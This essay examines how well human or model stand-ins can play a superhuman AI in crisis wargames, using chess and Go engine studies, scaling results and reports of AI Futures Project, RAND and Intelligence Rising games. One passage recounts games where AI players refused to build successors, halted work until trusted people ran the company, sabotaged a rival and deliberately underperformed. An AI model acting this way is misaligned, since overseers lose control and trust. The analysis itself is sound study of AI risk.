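Vinge's own claim was broader than the principle named after him. He argued that creating superhuman intelligence would make the future beyond it unknowable, not just the exact moves of the superhuman minds. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) collects comments on Vinge's ideas from 13 people, several of whom thought this claim went too far.

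The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose reply Yampolskiy quotes, thought that people could predict some things with reasonable confidence. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences were competing, he thought people should be able to predict some of their behaviour using economic reasoning. He also suggested that a superintelligence's values would largely determine what the world would look like, so people could predict a lot by working out what values its creators would give it.

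These predictions are of limited use in a crisis game. The first is about the very long run, while a game usually covers weeks or months. The last holds only if the AI's creators gave it the values they intended, and many crisis games start from the premise that they failed.

The physicist Michael Nielsen called it "ridiculous" to claim that people could make no useful predictions about a world dominated by AI. Even if their predictions became much less reliable, they could still rule some things out, for example by using the laws of physics. An adjudicator can use such limits to reject impossible moves. However clever the AI is, it can't send a message faster than light or keep running on a computer without power. But physics rules out few of the things that officials worry about, such as a persuasive phone call or an undiscovered software flaw.

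In his response, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that human-level minds could understand higher ones, at least in a general way. He still leaned intuitively towards the strong claim, but he was more confident in a milder one, that progress in a superhuman world would be less knowable than past progress. He accepted that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that even superhuman minds could not reach. He also thought people should keep speculating about what such minds would be like, and called this a matter of life and death if the minds arrived gradually.

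## Chess measurements: how often weaker players find the stronger player's move

Two chess players 400 Elo points apart could in principle agree on about 99 per cent of their moves. Researchers can measure how often stronger and weaker players actually agree by running one chess program at several strengths and comparing the moves the versions choose in the same position.

### The agreement table

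McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, took positions from games that people played on Lichess in December 2019. They sorted the games into nine groups by the players' ratings, from 1100 to 1900, and drew 10,000 games from each group. They left out the first ten moves of every game, five by each side, because many players have memorized their openings. They also left out moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, which may be almost random. About 500,000 positions remained in each group.

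The researchers then compared the moves that different programs picked in these positions. Leela learned chess by playing against itself, and they used versions from throughout its training, from weak early ones to superhuman late ones. Stockfish searches through possible continuations, and they weakened it by limiting its depth, which is how far ahead it may look. The strongest versions they tested were a Leela rated 3200 and Stockfish at depth 15.

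| Weaker version | Positions in which it picked the same move as the strongest version of the same program |
|---|---|
| Leela, rated 1000 | 28% |
| Leela, rated 1600 | 36% |
| Leela, rated 2200 | 48% |
| Leela, rated 2700 | 62% |
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 45% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 47% |
| Stockfish, depth 9 | 63% |
| Stockfish, depth 11 | 69% |

For both programs, these move-matching rates rise as the weaker version gets closer in strength to the strongest one. But even the closest pair, Stockfish at depths 11 and 15, differed on 31 per cent of moves, so real players differ far more often than is logically necessary.

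The Leela ratings come from the program's own scale and are not comparable with human ratings. A reader can use them to tell which version is stronger, but can't use the Elo formula to work out by how much.

Many of the matches are probably on easy moves. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that programs predicted human moves more accurately when the best move in a position was much better than the second best. Often the best move in such a position is obvious, such as recapturing a piece. If programs agree with each other for the same reason, a weaker version's 62 per cent match rate includes many moves that almost anyone would find, and its misses are concentrated in the harder positions.

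### A different move can be just as good

The strongest versions of Leela and Stockfish picked the same move in only 47 per cent of positions. Both play far better than the people whose games the positions came from, so most of their disagreements are unlikely to be blunders. They may be choosing different good moves.

Stockfish at depth 1 also chose the same move as the strongest Leela 47 per cent of the time. Searching to depth 15 makes Stockfish much stronger, but it did not make Stockfish agree with Leela more often. A stand-in could likewise become much stronger without playing more like the target system.

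Human experts also depart from a program's choices without playing worse. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020) studied more than 100,000 moves from professional tournaments between 2014 and 2017. The researchers compared the players' moves with those of a program of similar strength, and used a much stronger program to judge both. Players who were behind departed from the first program's choices more often, and those departures were associated with better results. The researchers found the same pattern in quick decisions and attribute it to intuition and experience.

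Maia is a family of networks that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained on human games to predict human moves. The version that imitates 1900-rated players picked the same move as the strongest Leela in 63 per cent of positions, the most surprising figure in the agreement table. The Leela rated 2700 matched the strongest Leela slightly less often, and the strongest Stockfish did so much less often.

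In the games between good amateurs rated 1900, the players chose the strongest Leela's move 46 per cent of the time. Maia's figure is 63 per cent, but Maia picks the one move it considers most likely for players at that level, which probably filters out many of the slips that individuals make. A person playing the AI in a crisis game makes such slips, so 46 per cent is the better comparison.

### Newer figures

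The agreement table dates from 2020, and researchers have since trained networks specifically to copy strong programs. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to copy Stockfish 16 without searching ahead. One network learned to predict Stockfish's best move directly and was right in 56.7 per cent of test positions. Another learned to estimate how good each legal move was and played the highest-rated one, which matched Stockfish's move in 63.0 per cent of positions.

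The difference of 6.3 percentage points means two or three more matching moves in a 40-move game. In a tournament, however, the second network rated 492 Elo points higher than the first, which corresponds to an expected score of about 0.94 per game.

Copying also has limits when the network is large and has plenty of examples. The largest network learned from about 15 billion of Stockfish's evaluations and reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. In a tournament between programs, it still finished 412 points behind the version of Stockfish it had learned from. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that perfect copying was "still beyond reach".

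The most recent measurements are in *Chessformer*, by Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), who trained several small networks on the moves that Leela chose after searching ahead. The networks matched those moves 56.6 to 58.5 per cent of the time, and the network with the highest rate was 83 Elo points stronger than the one with the lowest. No network could get close to 100 per cent, because Leela's choices are partly random and some positions have several best moves.

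Each percentage point of agreement corresponded to about 78 Elo points in the first of these studies and about 44 in the second, so there is no fixed ratio between agreement and Elo. Two excellent players can also disagree on more than half of their moves, as the strongest versions of Leela and Stockfish do. Even if organisers learned their stand-in's move-matching rate, they would still not know how strong the stand-in was.

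A low prediction rate can also result from a weak player's inconsistency rather than from sophisticated play. Monroe and colleagues built a new version of Maia that predicts 57.1 per cent of human moves, compared with 51.6 per cent for the original on the same test. The improvement was largest for strong players. For weak and intermediate players, accuracy seems to level off at around 50 per cent, which Monroe and colleagues attribute to inconsistent play.

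### Ten matches in a row

As in the example of the three decisive moments, the chance of matching a whole plan falls quickly with its length. For ten independent moves in a row, the highest and lowest Leela rates give:

0.62¹⁰ ≈ 0.008

0.28¹⁰ ≈ 0.000003

The Leela version rated 2700 would therefore reproduce ten of the strongest version's moves in about 0.8 per cent of attempts, and the version rated 1000 would do so in about three attempts in a million.

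The independence assumption probably makes these numbers too low, because easy positions tend to occur in the same games. Suppose half of all games are simple, with a matching rate of 90 per cent, and half are difficult, with a rate of 34 per cent. The average is still 62 per cent, but the chance of ten matches in a row rises to about 17 per cent, nearly all of it from the simple games. The higher figure is of little use to someone running a crisis game, because a crisis is unlikely to be simple.

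At a rate of 47 per cent, the strongest Stockfish would reproduce ten of the strongest Leela's moves in about 0.05 per cent of attempts, but it would still be a formidable opponent, so the calculation does not predict who wins. It does show that a single game cannot be treated as a preview of what the target system would do. After the first move that differs from the target system's, the players face a different position, and everything they learn from then on is about a game that the target system might never have entered.

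### How much one strong move is worth

Matching rates count every move equally. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) measured how much moves differ in importance. Keren studied how much a player gains by cheating with a strong program only once or twice in a game, which is hard to detect.

In Keren's experiment, two copies of Stockfish played each other at a strength of 1500, roughly that of a player just past the beginner stage. A third copy, set to its maximum of 3190 and stronger than the world champion, could step in to choose a limited number of White's moves. Each average score comes from a million games, so very little of the difference between scores is due to chance. Without help, White averaged 0.515, slightly above half because White moves first.

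Keren tried three ways of deciding when the helper should step in. The simplest was to pick the moments at random. In the second, the helper simulated the weak player's likely move before each of White's turns, estimated how much higher White's expected score would be with its own move instead, and stepped in if the gain exceeded a threshold. With a single intervention, the best threshold was about 0.2.

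The third was a look-ahead rule, which also estimated how much the helper could gain by waiting for a better opportunity. The helper stepped in only when acting now looked at least about as good as waiting. Keren fitted these estimates to 100,000 stored games.

| Strong moves allowed | Random moments | Threshold rule | Look-ahead rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.762 | 0.822 |
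| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 | not tested |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.907 | not tested |
| 5 | 0.585 | not tested | not tested |

One strong move at a random moment did not raise White's score, and five raised it by only 0.07. One strong move at a moment chosen by the look-ahead rule raised the score from about 0.51 to 0.71, and two raised it to 0.82.

The Elo formula can express the size of these effects as rating differences. A player would expect to score 0.705 against an opponent rated about 150 points lower, and 0.822 against one rated about 265 points lower. With four well-timed strong moves, White scored 0.907, almost exactly the expected score for a player with a 400-point advantage.

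A strong player's advantage is thus concentrated in a few moves, so a stand-in can match the target system on almost every move and still lack most of its strength. A stand-in who matches 95 per cent of the moves in a 40-move game misses two. If the look-ahead rule would have picked those two, the stand-in has missed much of the stronger player's advantage.

Choosing the right moment also takes skill. The helper's move was equally strong at random and well-chosen moments, so the whole difference between 0.512 and 0.705 comes from timing. Keren's rules selected the right moments by comparing the weak player's likely moves with the strong player's. The weak player can't make that comparison because it doesn't know the strong player's move. A person playing the AI may therefore pass a decisive moment without noticing it.

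Even the look-ahead rule did not always choose the best moment to step in. In a further test, Keren continued each game in two versions, one where the helper stepped in at the first suitable moment and one where it waited for the next. Counting only the better result from each pair raised the average from 0.705 to 0.743. Some of that increase is luck, because the better of two uncertain results is higher on average even if the timing makes no difference.

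People would probably gain less than these programs did, because a brilliant move is worth less to a player who can't follow it up. Keren compared the programs with 1500-rated players on Lichess and found that people are worse at turning a good position into a win, by about 0.08 points on average. Subtracting that from the result for one well-timed move leaves about 0.63, which is still a substantial gain.

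### Move 37

The best-known decisive move that people would not have predicted was played in Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was so unusual that professional commentators first took it for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

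In a post published just after the match, Google put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000. The post gives the source only as "our data", but AlphaGo's policy network produced such estimates. It first learned from expert games which moves people tend to play, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page. AlphaGo then improved by playing against itself and used search to choose its moves, so it could play a move that its model of human play rated very unlikely.

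A stand-in who chose moves according to those human probabilities, as RandomBlue does with an observer's guesses, would have played move 37 once in 10,000 attempts. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* report describes the move as apparently the turning point, although Lee said afterwards that he had never felt he was ahead.

Google gave Lee's own 78th move in the fourth game the same 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, and it led to his only win. So the right person under pressure may find a move that almost no one else would play. Both moves are famous because they worked, and people forget the many very unlikely moves that lose.

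People can also learn from moves they would not have found. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes chess ideas, extracted from AlphaZero, that may go beyond existing human knowledge. After studying the ideas, four top grandmasters got better at solving positions that illustrated them. But the researchers had access to AlphaZero, while the organisers of a crisis game usually have no access to the target system.

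### From the chessboard to a crisis

Unlike chess, a crisis has no fixed list of moves, so the matching rate depends on how finely someone describes the actions. Nearly every stand-in would match the target system if the action were described as trying to delay a shutdown, but none would if it were described as the exact wording of a message to the minister. The 62 per cent in the agreement table therefore has no equivalent in a crisis game, and organisers should not use it to estimate how realistic their stand-in is.

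Both chess players also see the whole board. In a crisis, officials may not know what the AI has done, or even that it has done anything, and the AI may not know what the officials are planning. Chess provides no evidence on whether hidden information would make the stand-in's weakness matter less or more. It could matter less because even a superhuman AI would have to guess about things it can't observe, or more because a more capable AI may be much better at hiding what it does.

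Chess and Go also need no adjudicator, so the commentators' first opinion of move 37 did not affect the game. In a crisis game, an adjudicator with the same opinion could have immediately ruled that the move failed. Keren's helper also depended on reliable estimates of each move's value, and no one has such estimates for crisis-game moves such as phoning a minister.

The possibility that a few moves decide the outcome probably carries over from chess to other conflicts. In many conflicts, one undiscovered software flaw or one well-timed lie could matter more than months of routine activity. But testing this in a crisis game would be very difficult, because each game takes hours. The AI Futures Project has run about 30 four-hour games, far fewer than Keren's million.

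Suppose organisers ran 30 games with an ordinary stand-in and 30 with one who found one more decisive move per game. If that move were worth as much as in Keren's experiment, the AI's average score would be about 0.19 higher with the better stand-in. But if every game ended in a clear win or loss, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.12 between two sets of 30 games. The organisers therefore could not confidently tell the better stand-in from a lucky one, even after 240 hours of play.

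## What helps a weaker player come closer to a stronger one

The argument that a weaker player cannot reproduce a stronger one's moves assumes that both have the same time and tools. The organisers of a crisis game can instead give the stand-in for the AI more time, more people, better software or examples to learn from. They can also write the scenario so that the AI looks cleverer, or make things harder for the officials.

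### More thinking time

A game-playing program uses computing power during training, to learn which moves tend to be good, and during a game, to search ahead from the current position. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far one use can replace the other in Hex, where two players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins.

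Jones trained about 200 networks by having them play against themselves, and saved 2,800 versions from different stages of training. Some of the versions trained on a 9×9 board then played with different amounts of search, from one position per move to 512. A version with a tenth of the training needed about 15 times as much search to play equally well.

The extra search needed multiplies as the gap in training grows. A program with a hundredth of the training would need 15 × 15 = 225 times as much search. If a stand-in could make up for lower ability with extra time at the same rate, a half-hour round would last more than 112 hours. People are not Hex programs, so this is only an illustration, but no organiser could allow a round anywhere near that long. Extra search also helped each version only up to a point, after which its play levelled off.

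Jones found that a program with twice its opponent's computing power wins about two thirds of their games. He compares this to a simpler game in which each player draws one random number per unit of computing power and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins that game two thirds of the time. Jones accepts that the match may be a coincidence, but if it isn't, thinking longer is like drawing more numbers. However, both players in the simpler game draw from the same range. A stand-in who can't think of the target system's best plans is drawing from a range with a lower upper limit, which more draws do not raise.

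Later results suggest that the pattern found in Hex also appears in other games and in language models. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes work by Neumann and Gros, who found a similar relationship between training and playing strength in the board games Connect Four and Pentago. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares language models' scores on a difficult science test with the number of tokens, or word fragments, that they used. The better-trained models needed 111,300 tokens to reach a score that models with a tenth of the training needed 1.6 million to reach. Ruiloba Portilla puts the increase at about 25 times, but these two counts give about 14 times, which is close to Jones's figure.

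How much a model gains from extra thinking depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two related models, one with nine times as much training as the other. On a hard programming test, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token. On an easier test, the smaller model gained more. Extra thinking therefore seems to help a weak model least on hard problems. Planning for a superhuman AI in a crisis is surely one of them.

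One estimate is more favourable to extra thinking. In published charts for a mathematics contest, 100 times more thinking raised a model's score from about 20 to 80 per cent. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated that the same improvement would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* calls this interesting but draws only tentative conclusions, because the estimate rests on a few points from charts with no numbers on one axis. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, training and thinking can replace each other only within a limited range, often a few factors of ten.

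People do not always benefit from long thought either. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026) studied more than 215,000 moves by professional chess players in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*. Players with more time left on the clock were slightly more likely to find the best move. But in long games, each extra minute spent on a move was associated with a chance of finding it that was 1.8 percentage points lower, even after the researchers accounted for the position's complexity. This is probably because players think longest when they are unsure, and often stay unsure, rather than because thinking made their moves worse.

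A weaker player has extra time to prepare before the target system exists, but the history of Go suggests that even long preparation can leave a large gap. People had studied the game for thousands of years when AlphaGo Master, a later version of AlphaGo, beat the world's top player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him as saying that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts the best human rating at no more than 3,900 and that of AlphaGo Zero, a still later version, at 5,185. By the Elo formula, a human rated 3,900 would score about one point in 1,600 games against AlphaGo Zero.

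### Teams and tools

In 1998, Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which both could consult a chess program. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Kasparov (2010) explains in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the programs cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Good tools can therefore close the gap between two players, at least when the stronger player's advantage is in something the tools do well.

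In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered with computers, and a strong player with a fairly weak laptop could beat Hydra, a chess supercomputer. But the winners were two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, rated 1685 and 1381. They won the final 2.5 to 1.5 against a grandmaster who had computers and a partner rated above 2600, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005).

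Cramton and Stephen describe their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They ran several chess programs on three ordinary computers. For each move they picked a few candidates, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or from what the programs agreed on. Each explored different continuations, and they compared the promising ones across programs. They also knew how each program tended to misjudge positions. Before the final, Stephen had played hundreds of games with one opening to test ideas, and the pair used that opening to win the third game. Their method worked worst in very complex positions, where they ran out of time.

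Kasparov correctly concluded that weak players with a better process can beat strong players with a worse one. But the amateurs were using programs that played far better chess than either of them, and their opponents had similar programs. The tournament shows that a good process gets more out of strong tools, but it doesn't show that a good process can replace them.

People did not stay ahead of computers in every later event. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that in June 2007 a 32-processor machine playing alone came first among 112 participants in the main stage of another freestyle tournament. According to Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007), the machine finished sixth in the final later that month, and a married couple using computers won.

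Organisers of a crisis game can already copy the amateurs' method by replacing the single stand-in with a small team that uses several language models. Each model would propose plans, and the others would look for flaws in them. This would probably produce a much better opponent than one person with half an hour. The team would still lack a program that reliably recognises a good move, which Cramton and Stephen had. A language model can give its opinion on whether a minister would believe a forged message, but nobody can check that opinion the way a chess program checks a sacrifice.

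A very large team can also draw against a stronger player. In 2025, more than 143,000 people voted on moves against Magnus Carlsen, the world's top player, and drew. LatestLY's *Chess grandmaster Magnus Carlsen is forced into a draw* (2025) reports that each side had 24 hours per move and that Chess.com had predicted a clear win for Carlsen. The crowd also had five coaches. This is only one game, though, and crowds have lost others. Paul notes in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* that Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 people in 2024 and that Carlsen beat a Norwegian crowd in 2014.

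### Records of strong play

A player can also study how a stronger one plays. Ruoss and colleagues trained a network on Stockfish's evaluations, which a single copy of Stockfish would need about 24 years to produce. The network reached grandmaster level in fast games without searching ahead. It did more than memorise the evaluations, since it solved 95 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles and only about 1 per cent of the puzzles started from a position in its training data.

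The network's Lichess rating was 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. A stand-in trained this way could likewise seem superhuman to the officials in a crisis game and still be much weaker than the target system.

People learn from records too. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021 and found that their decisions improved significantly after AlphaGo's victory. According to *Computers and chess masters*, the improvement began when a strong program became freely available in early 2017 and reached about two percentage points in less than two years. Go players in the Korean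 army, who had no access to such a program, did not improve significantly. They presumably knew that a machine had beaten Lee Sedol, but players can't find better moves just by knowing that they exist.

There are no game records to learn from for an AI that nobody has built. In 2010, for example, nobody could have trained a player on AlphaGo's games. Ruoss and colleagues point out that their method needs a strong source of answers and is unlikely to do much better than that source. Likewise, Schut and colleagues could not have taught their grandmasters before AlphaZero existed.

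Organisers have records of past crises, cyberattacks and the behaviour of present-day AI. A stand-in who studies these records can learn to play like the people and systems they describe. Inventing records of the target system's moves would not help, because the writer would already have to know those moves.

Even after the target system exists, its records may be much less useful than Stockfish's. Stockfish can evaluate every legal move in millions of positions, but a real crisis happens only once, and nobody can replay it to find out what a different action would have achieved.

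### Averaging out errors

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, used chess to test whether a model trained on human data can do better than the people who produced it. They trained networks to predict the next move in human games from Lichess, using only games by players below a certain rating. The networks received neither the rules nor the players' ratings.

The result depended on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, a network plays each move about as often as it predicts the players in its data would. Near 0, it almost always plays the move with the highest predicted probability. With the temperature near 0, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

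Suppose that in some position the players find the right move 40 per cent of the time and make each of six different mistakes 10 per cent of the time. A network that copies these frequencies is also right 40 per cent of the time, but one that always picks the most common move is right every time. Picking the most common move is in effect a vote among the players, and the right move wins because the wrong votes are split six ways.

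Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their simplified setting, a network that perfectly copies how often players choose each move can't outperform the best player in its data. Its average result equals the average of the players' results, which can't be higher than the best player's. A network that always chooses the most common move can exceed this limit, but only if the players make different mistakes. If 60 per cent of the players in the example made the same mistake, the network would make it every time.

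The network trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the stronger players' games were less varied. Random errors may explain the difference between players rated 1000 and 1500, but they don't explain the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000. Players rated 1500 also lack some of the knowledge that stronger players have, and voting can't supply it because none of the voters has it.

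For the network trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some. As in Keren's experiment with a strong helper, a few moves account for much of the difference.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found other ways for a model to do better than its sources. They invented a world of fictional people and places and created simulated experts who each knew part of it. When 100 experts each knew 20 per cent of the facts and made independent errors, a model trained on their writing answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. Training on many experts works like a vote, which fails when they share misconceptions, but a model can still learn nearly everything if the experts write mostly about what they know.

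In the hardest test, each question required combining two facts, and no single expert knew both. The model answered 34 per cent of these questions correctly, compared with 20 per cent for a simple guessing method. When it could write out the intermediate step, it answered more than 60 per cent correctly. So a model can give correct answers that none of its sources could have given.

So a language model can exceed its sources in the sense that it can beat each of the people it learned from. These experiments don't settle whether it can also produce an idea that goes beyond what all of them know together. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise, and Abreu and colleagues did not study the discovery of new skills.

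Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning, which rewards an answer that works even if no person would have written it. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself, won 89 of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Ke Jie. Human text therefore does not set a fixed limit on a language model's ability, and a model that plays the AI in a crisis game may well be better at it than any of the organisers. It will still be weaker than a target system whose developers used the same methods and took them further.

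Organisers can apply the voting method directly, because it doesn't require the target system. They could ask 100 people or model runs for the AI's next move and play the most common answer. This would remove many careless mistakes, but not mistakes that many voters share. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that 35 per cent of the crowd's votes on the fifth move went to a blunder that would have lost a piece, 700 votes short of winning the vote.

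A vote would also remove the best ideas if only one or two people had them, so it would never have chosen AlphaGo's move 37. Organisers who want surprising moves should collect the rare proposals, but someone then has to recognise the brilliant one among many bad ones.

### The scenario designer's devices

Novelists also have to make characters seem cleverer than their authors. In his guide to writing intelligent characters, which Arbital summarises, Yudkowsky describes three ways to do this, each of which has an equivalent in crisis games.

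An author can plant something useful in an early chapter for a character to use later. The organisers of a crisis game can do the same, for example by writing a forgotten maintenance password into the scenario and giving it to whoever plays the AI. When the AI uses the password to enter a power company's network, the officials see an impressive attack, though it required little thought during the game. RAND's organisers did something similar by having AI agents spread worldwide before the officials knew about them. However, the game can't show whether a real AI would have found such an opening, or whether better precautions would have closed it.

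An author can also choose only puzzles the character can solve, so that the character seems able to handle anything. Organisers do this when they base a crisis on a type of cyberattack they already understand, so that the stand-in always has a competent move available. But because the game includes only known attacks, officials who stop them all learn little about defending against new ones. The AI may also seem too reliable, because a real one would sometimes face problems it couldn't solve.

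Finally, an author can declare that a good-sounding plan works. In a crisis game, the adjudicator decides whether it does. If the AI's plan has five steps, each with an independent 70 per cent chance of success, the whole plan should work about 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). An adjudicator who always lets such plans succeed because they sound clever makes the AI succeed about six times as often as it should.

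Yudkowsky accepts that these devices can make a character more intelligent than the author's effort alone would, but adds, "You cannot get something for nothing." In a crisis game, the drawback is that organisers decide in advance something the game might otherwise have tested. They should record what they planted, as with the results an adjudicator grants, so that nobody later mistakes it for a finding.

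### Handicapping the officials

Organisers can weaken the stand-in's opponents instead of strengthening the stand-in. In 2019, the US Army War College brought together about two dozen officers and civilian experts to work out how a wargame could represent military AI that did not yet exist. They wanted a game within ten months and had no new money. Breaking Defense's *Simulating A Super Brain* describes their ideas, and its author contributed to some of them.

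One way to give the AI-assisted team an advantage was to put all its players in the same room, where they could talk freely. The other side's commander and subordinates would sit in separate rooms and communicate only through an umpire, and their orders would arrive a turn late. The umpire could also show the AI-assisted team where the pieces were now, and the other side where they had been one or two turns earlier.

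This represents speed and coordination well. Many copies of an AI might share information almost instantly while officials wait for meetings and phone calls. Officials who play under these conditions can learn what it is like to respond to a situation that has already changed. If they have given a junior employee permission to disconnect a network without orders, they can see in the game whether that helps.

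The delay does not give the stand-in any better ideas. If a grandmaster had to choose each move before seeing an amateur's last one, the amateur might win easily, but still with an amateur's moves, and nobody watching would learn what a stronger player would have done. Similarly, delaying the officials' orders won't help the AI team find a flaw in a shutdown procedure that none of its members can find.

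The size of the handicap is also a guess. A one-turn delay may represent minutes in one game and months in another, and a long enough delay will make even a mediocre AI team win. A handicap can therefore make the AI look too dangerous overall while the game still leaves out its most dangerous moves. If the officials lose, organisers could rerun the game with a shorter delay to see how much the delay contributed to the loss.

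Some of the War College ideas address the quality of the plans. The AI team could have more players or more time, or post the situation online and collect hundreds of suggestions for its next move. These measures give the team more plans to choose from, but people still have to come up with the plans and pick one. Participants also suggested writing the game's software so that organisers could plug in stronger AI programs as they appeared. That could improve the plans, up to the level of the best program the organisers can get.

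## Crisis games with human players in the AI role

In a 1987 essay on wargames, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that a person, however rigorous or imaginative, can never "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". He called this an impossibility theorem, and a longer extract on the blog Conversable Economist shows that he meant it as the main argument for wargames.

An analyst working alone can examine only the possibilities that come to mind. In a game, another player does something the analyst never considered, and the analyst has to respond. Games also motivate people and let them try policies they would not yet propose seriously. Schelling saw no reason in principle why ordinary analysis couldn't reach the same insights without these last two advantages, but he thought it could not supply another person's ideas.

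Twelve players will think of more plans than one player would, because they have different blind spots. But if a plan would occur only to a superhuman AI, none of the 12 will think of it, and adding more people won't help. Schelling's examples of roles included a Russian leader, a terrorist and the UN Secretary-General, all of whom a person of similar ability can play.

### Games in which a person plays the AI

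One participant in the AI Futures Project's exercise described two games that ended in opposite ways. As in Adler's game, a person played the AIs and drew the AIs' goals at random.

The first game assumed that the US government was more competent, and more worried about AI, than the participant expects it to be. That government led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second game, China had the competent and worried government, which wanted to prevent both a catastrophe and American dominance in AI. The other players behaved roughly as they would expect their real counterparts to, and the AIs won easily.

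The participant attributes the difference to bargaining power. The US had more computing power and more influence, so China had little to offer the US in exchange for stopping. Even Brazil, a trading partner, was afraid to support China's proposal. China also had little time, because the scenario started about nine months before superintelligence. One of the organisers thought China could have played more boldly.

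This explanation is plausible, but it is based on one game of each kind, and the person playing the AIs may have affected both results. A more capable AI might have broken up the American pause, for example by convincing each government that the other was cheating. The humans' easy win shows that a pause can work if it holds, but not that it would hold against a more capable AI.

Other participants have described games in which the AI player refused to do work that everyone expected of it. In one, all the AIs had dangerous goals but refused to build more capable successors because they doubted they could control them. In another, the US government had taken over the leading AI company, and the company's AI stopped improving AI systems until people it trusted were in charge, though it was still willing to sabotage China's progress.

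In a third game, the Western AI had good intentions, but the other players didn't know this. Whenever they tried to get it to show its full abilities, it announced that it was deliberately underperforming. The other Western players were horrified and assumed it was hostile. After the game, its player explained that it had been trying to ensure a smooth transition.

These games show the benefit Schelling described. The players found a reason why an AI might not want to improve itself as fast as possible, whereas an organiser writing a script might easily have assumed that any AI would. But the players found it by asking what they would do in the AI's place, and it might not apply to a real system, which might know how to control its successor. The stories are also players' recollections of single games, so they can't show how often an AI would behave this way.

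### Games in which nobody plays the AI

*Intelligence Rising*, the game from Cambridge, has no AI player. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw lessons from 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. In the standard version, two teams play the US and Chinese governments and two play technology companies. AI appears as a diagram of technologies that the teams unlock by investing in research. When a team deploys the most advanced kind of AI, a dice roll usually determines whether it is safe.

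The AI in this game therefore never makes a plan, tells a lie or resists a shutdown. The lessons are about people and institutions:

- Companies usually race each other. They stress safety when they talk to governments and often neglect it internally.
- Teams that fall behind often attack the leader, usually by hacking and sometimes by military force.
- Agreements to slow down are rare, and at least one team usually breaks them.
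- No team ever delayed deployment because of safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

Human players are much better suited to playing other people than to playing a superhuman AI, but they still find some human roles hard. The facilitators noticed that even US citizens struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. A player who can't convincingly portray a familiar kind of politician is unlikely to do better with a superhuman AI, which nobody has encountered.

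Some of the lessons also come partly from the game's rules. The designers built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and then observed that companies outpaced governments in most games. Companies may well outpace governments in the real world too, but the games aren't independent evidence of this. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge such problems. The three facilitators helped design the game, ruled on its events and co-wrote the study, and they had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games.

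RAND's Day After AGI exercises use a written scenario instead of an AI player. In the four runs that Smith and colleagues describe, the opening cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the officials don't know who is responsible. They wanted to prepare for a confrontation around Taiwan if China was behind the attack and to get China's help locking down networks if a rogue AI was, but these responses were incompatible.

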